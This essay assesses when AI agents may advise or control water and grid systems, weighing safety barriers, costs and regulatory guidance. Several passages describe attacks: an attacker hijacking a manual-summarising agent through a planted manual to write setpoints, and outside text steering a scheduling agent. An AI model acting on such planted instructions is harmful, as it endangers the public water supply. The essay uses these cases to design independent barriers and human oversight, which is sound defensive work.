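Nuclear operators work under older rules for safety software. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a review of the nuclear regulator's guides found that those on safety-related software were also adequate for AI, although additional guidance may be needed. The guides also imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain radiation-safety tasks, so an AI adviser could help with the paperwork but could not replace the professional.

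The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing voluntary guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. In the concept note *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) describe the aim as giving infrastructure sectors "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". They list deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation among the sectors' needs. An LLM doesn't behave deterministically, so the software around it would have to meet those needs.

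### The case for exclusion

Alrich argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid. In his view, people accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk beforehand and the supplier can fix serious faults, and LLMs meet neither condition. Nobody can inspect a model well enough to rule out that it will disconnect a line in response to an emergency that doesn't exist. A supplier who blocks one bad behaviour can't be sure that it won't return in a slightly different form.

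Alrich wants 100% certainty, which no equipment on the grid provides. Protective relays sometimes disconnect healthy lines or fail to disconnect faulty ones. In NERC's records from the late 2010s, roughly 7% of relay operations were wrong. Engineers can accept these errors because they know how relays fail and design the grid to survive the loss of a line. They don't know nearly as well how an agent fails, so Alrich's worry about unpredictability is sound even though the standard of certainty is too strict. Alrich's point about repairs is weaker, because a utility can often fix the problem outside the model. For example, if the utility removes an agent's permission to disconnect lines, the agent can't disconnect one even when it wrongly detects an emergency.

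Another reason to exclude agents is that some harm is irreversible. If the pressure in a water main drops too far, dirty groundwater can enter through leaks. The utility can restore the pressure within an hour, but by then people may have drunk the water. This is a strong reason to keep agents away from actions that could cause such harm, but little reason to exclude an agent that looks up spare parts.

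Reliability is a problem for every agent that acts. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". A utility would need about 3,000 failure-free schedules to support a claim that an agent fails on fewer than one in 1,000. The utility therefore can't let safety depend on the agent's record. It can still use an agent if a simple checker screens the agent's output, because engineers can test the checker thoroughly.

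The remaining two arguments depend on how the system is designed. Attackers can choose what an agent reads, but they have much less influence if it accepts only numbers within fixed ranges. A common cause can defeat several barriers at once, as in the event tree where one shared library made a burst main thirty times as likely. The utility can, however, remove the shared parts it knows about. An agent that reads outside text, shares code with its barriers and can cause irreversible harm should have no access to the pumps, and few utilities need to build such an agent.

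### Mitchell and colleagues on full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) rank AI systems by how much control people give up. The lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs new code on its own. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level and that nobody should build agents at the highest level.

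One example is from 1980, when US warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for take-off before officers checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was false. Without those other systems, the officers would have had little reason to doubt the faulty display, so the example supports the need for independent information as much as the need for human control.

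Version B is not fully autonomous on this scale if it can only choose among a few fixed tools. It comes close if its framework also lets it write and run code, as many frameworks do. The pump schedule doesn't require that ability, so the utility can switch it off with little loss. But a complete ban on such agents seems too broad. For example, an agent on an isolated computer could write code to plot last year's water use from a copy of the data without being able to affect the pumps.

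### People and older software fail too

In February 2021, the setpoint for lye at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Lye is used to control the acidity of drinking water. An operator noticed the change and reversed it at once. Officials announced that a hacker had broken in. Two years later, the former city manager said that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake.

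The control software had accepted a value 111 times the normal one. A hard limit in the controller would have rejected that value, whether it came from a hacker, an employee or an AI agent. The treated water would also have taken more than a day to reach customers, which gave staff time to catch the error in other ways. Utilities need these protections even if they never use AI.

A utility that bans agents is still exposed to supply-chain attacks, because ordinary software also contains code that its owners have never read. The security company Black Duck examined 965 commercial codebases for a 2025 report and found open-source components in 97% of them.

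But the agent usually adds to these risks. The water utility keeps its controllers, its SCADA software and its operators, and the agent brings hundreds more packages. An agent would reduce the total risk only if it prevented more failures than it caused. For example, it might notice a wrong lye setpoint that a tired operator had missed, which it can do with read-only access.

### Defence at machine speed

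An attack as fast as the one in Booz Allen's laboratory test leaves human defenders little time to react. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests that AI could carry out several prepared responses at once, at machine speed, while people still make the high-impact decisions. The agency would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Sheh and Stanley also list autonomous incident response, with tested guardrails, as an example of AI in infrastructure.

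This is a good argument for office networks, where wrongly blocking a login might delay one employee by an hour. In a waterworks, isolating part of the network can cut operators off from the pumps. Suppose a defensive agent raised as many false alarms as the grid monitor that Hoque and colleagues tested, about six per eight-hour shift. If it disconnected the operators' screens for ten minutes each time, the operators would lose their screens for a total of three hours a day. An attacker could also trigger the disconnection on purpose.

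The utility can get much of the benefit by letting the defensive system cut only the link between the office and the control network, because the pumps can run without that link. A fixed rule can cut it as quickly as an LLM can. The utility also needs a way to revoke the defensive agent's powers, since an attack may have compromised the agent too. According to Inside Privacy, NIST's preliminary draft of a separate cyber security profile includes defining conditions for disabling AI autonomy during risk response.

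None of this supports giving the pump scheduler direct control. A reservoir takes hours to empty, which leaves time for a person to review the scheduler's decisions, and a pressure surge happens so fast that an automatic switch has to stop it.

### What it costs to do without

In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow judged complex, tightly coupled systems by weighing each one's potential for catastrophe against the cost of its alternatives. He would have abandoned nuclear power but kept and improved chemical plants and air traffic control. Agents can be judged the same way, and the relevant alternative is often a less powerful agent.

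Suppose the pumps for reservoir 1 draw 200 kilowatts, and the agent moves seven hours of pumping each day to a time when electricity is $50 per megawatt-hour cheaper. That saves 0.2 × 7 × 50 = $70 a day, or about $25,550 a year. The utility gets this saving in both version A and version B because the schedule is the same. Version B also saves the operator ten minutes a day, which at $60 an hour is worth $3,650 a year.

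Suppose a burst main costs $1 million and the operator in version A would catch 90% of the schedules that would cause one. The event tree for version B gave 0.0005 burst mains a year with the independent pressure switch, so removing the operator adds 0.9 × 0.0005 × $1 million = $450 a year in expected damage. If the limit shares a library with the agent, the rate is 0.015 a year and the added damage is $13,500 a year.

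| Effect of moving from version A to version B | Independent pressure switch | Limit shares a library with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator time saved per year | $3,650 | $3,650 |
| Added damage per year | $450 | $13,500 |
| Net effect | +$3,200 | −$9,850 |

*Illustrative figures. They leave out injuries, dry reservoirs and the cost of a checker.*

Even in the good case, the utility gains little from direct control. Excluding the agent would cost the utility up to $25,550 a year, although a simple timer might recover much of that. Direct control could be more worthwhile where an agent handles far more decisions than people can review, but California's grid operator handles its many outage requests with agents that only advise.

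### Bans and hidden use

Some staff will use AI whether or not their employer allows it. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Both companies sell AI products, and most respondents worked in offices, so the figure may be much lower in control rooms. But an operator who types reservoir levels into a chatbot on a private phone gets advice that is neither checked nor logged.

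CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. This fits the move into the control loop that Robert Lee of Dragos describes, and it means that a utility that bans agents could buy one without knowing it. The agencies advise operators to demand contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features, report any sign that the AI gives improper advice, and let the operator switch the features off.

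If Lee is right about the trend, a ban without technical enforcement will fail. A utility can stop agents from writing setpoints by withholding the login and network path they need. It has much less control over whether staff ask an agent for advice, because they can do that on a phone. The practical policy is to block unauthorised control technically and offer staff an approved tool for reading manuals and planning work.

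### Can a task be low-risk by itself?

An agent whose job is to summarise pump manuals can still be dangerous if it can use the command line on a server that also stores a login for the SCADA system. An attacker who takes over the agent through a planted manual could then write setpoints. The attacker in the agencies' purchasing example got in much the same way, through a minor tool.

An agent without such access can still cause harm if others rely on its output. Suppose the manual agent wrongly reports a minimum reservoir level of 20 centimetres, and the scheduling agent uses that figure in its plan. An error in a low-risk task has then made a later task dangerous. An agent can also gain access gradually. The utility might give the manual agent access to maintenance tickets in May and permission to send work orders in June, without ever approving the combination. ASD's ACSC and its partners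 want mechanisms that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself, but staff can also move it into them by adding permissions.

The EU's approach covers only part of the risk because it depends heavily on a system's intended purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a system that forecasts imbalances on the power grid. A faulty forecast could mislead market participants and affect the grid's stability, yet the Commission does not consider the system high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm. That may be a sensible limit for a law, which has to be predictable, but a utility's own assessment should include indirect links because a failure can spread through them.

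The utility therefore cannot judge a task low-risk without considering the systems and people it connects to. It needs to know what an attacker could do with everything the agent can access, and who acts on the agent's output without checking it. Both answers can change when a tool, data source or vendor feature is added, so the utility should reassess the task each time.

### Six questions

The utility answers six questions about each proposed use, drawn from the arguments on both sides. In answering, it assumes the agent takes the worst action its permissions allow, and it includes what could happen if anyone relies on the agent's output.

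| Question | What direct control requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Severity: could it injure people or interrupt an essential service? | If it couldn't, ordinary office security is enough and the other questions don't matter |
| 2. Reversibility: can staff undo the physical effect before it does harm? | They can, or an automatic barrier prevents the effect |
| 3. Time: do staff have long enough to intervene? | They do, or an automatic barrier acts first |
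| 4. Inputs: who can influence what the agent reads? | Only known senders, through values within fixed ranges |
| 5. Independence: what still works if the agent, its code and its data are all wrong? | At least one barrier against each serious harm, which the agent can't change |
| 6. Fallback: can staff do the job without the agent? | They have done so recently |

If the answer to question 2, 3, 4 or 5 is unsatisfactory, the agent may only advise, and the person who decides needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If no such information exists, the utility should exclude the agent from the task. It should also exclude the agent if the action would weaken a barrier, or if staff can't do the job without the agent. Staff who can't plan the pumping themselves are unlikely to recognise a bad plan, and they couldn't take over if the utility had to switch the agent off after an attack.

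Adding up points for the answers would be a mistake. A task could then score well on five questions and pass even though nothing would stop a burst main. For question 3, the utility can compare two times:

time until harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

A utility can't measure the model's reliability well enough to depend on it, so reliability is not among the questions. It still affects whether the agent is worth having, since a scheduler saves little work if the operator rejects its plans every third day.

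This standard is stricter than the one for human operators, whom utilities trust with logins that could also do great damage. The difference is reasonable because a utility can train an operator for years and ask afterwards why something went wrong, and a single operator's mistake doesn't occur at 100 utilities on the same night. A more serious concern is that the utility assesses its own answers. A manager who has already bought the agent has a reason to conclude that the barriers are independent, so someone outside the project should check.

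### Five tasks at the water utility

The last column assumes that the utility is in the EU and is a designated critical entity. It is an interpretation of the draft guidelines and could change.

| Task | Deciding point | Result | Probable EU class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising manuals | No access to the plant | Allow, but staff open the original for hazardous work | Not high-risk |
| Drafting work orders | A wrong order could endanger a crew | Advice only | Not high-risk |
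| Proposing schedules (version A) | The operator can check the levels independently | Advice only | Probably not high-risk |
| Writing setpoints (version B) | Outside text and no independent barrier against an empty reservoir | Not as designed; possible with changes | Unclear |
| Changing safety limits | The action can weaken a barrier | Exclude | High-risk |

An agent that searches equipment manuals can work on a copy of the documents, without access to a command line or the control network. If it then gives staff a wrong part number, they can correct the mistake with a phone call. But a wrong summary of how to change a chlorine cylinder could injure someone, so for that job the agent should only find the page, and staff should follow the original procedure.

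To draft work orders, the agent reads maintenance tickets, some of which contain text from customers and contractors. It might name the wrong pump, or take a pump out of service on a hot day when the town needs both. A supervisor should check the pump number and the forecast before releasing each order. The crew's own lock on the power supply protects them even if the supervisor misses a mistake. The agent still saves time searching old tickets and writing the draft.

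Version A is suitable if the operator receives the schedule several hours before pumping starts and sees reservoir levels that haven't passed through the agent. The agent may read bulletins, because a person decides what to do with its conclusions. Operators also need to plan the pumping themselves occasionally, or the agent will eventually be excluded under question 6.

Version B fails as originally designed. It reads bulletins, and no independent device stops a reservoir from slowly emptying. It may also leave staff too little time to respond. Suppose they need up to 2.5 hours: an hour to notice a falling level, an hour to find the cause and half an hour to restore the pumping. If reservoir 1 starts at 1.5 metres, it falls to the 1-metre minimum in two hours. If the checker keeps the level at 2 metres or higher, staff have four hours on a normal day and about 2 hours and 50 minutes on a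 hot one. This is only just enough, and it doesn't help if a broken pump stops them refilling the reservoir.

The utility could fix these faults by removing the bulletins, enforcing the 2-metre reserve and adding a float switch that starts the pumps through its own wiring. It would also need hard limits in the PLC, setpoints that expire, and a fallback that staff have practised. The pressure switch already covers a burst main, as long as it stays separate. With these changes, version B would be defensible, but it would save the operator only about ten minutes a day, so version A is the better choice for this utility.

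Changing safety limits is different because the limits protect the town from the agent's own mistakes. Adding another checker wouldn't solve this, since the agent would need permission to change what the checker enforces. Letting the agent only tighten limits would also be unsafe. If it lowered the pressure at which the pumps shut off from 100 to 40 psi, they might stop during normal operation and leave the town without water. Engineers change these limits perhaps once every few years, after a new hazard analysis, so an agent would save little time. The agent can collect past alarm records for that analysis, but engineers should choose the new limit and set it with a key or a screwdriver.
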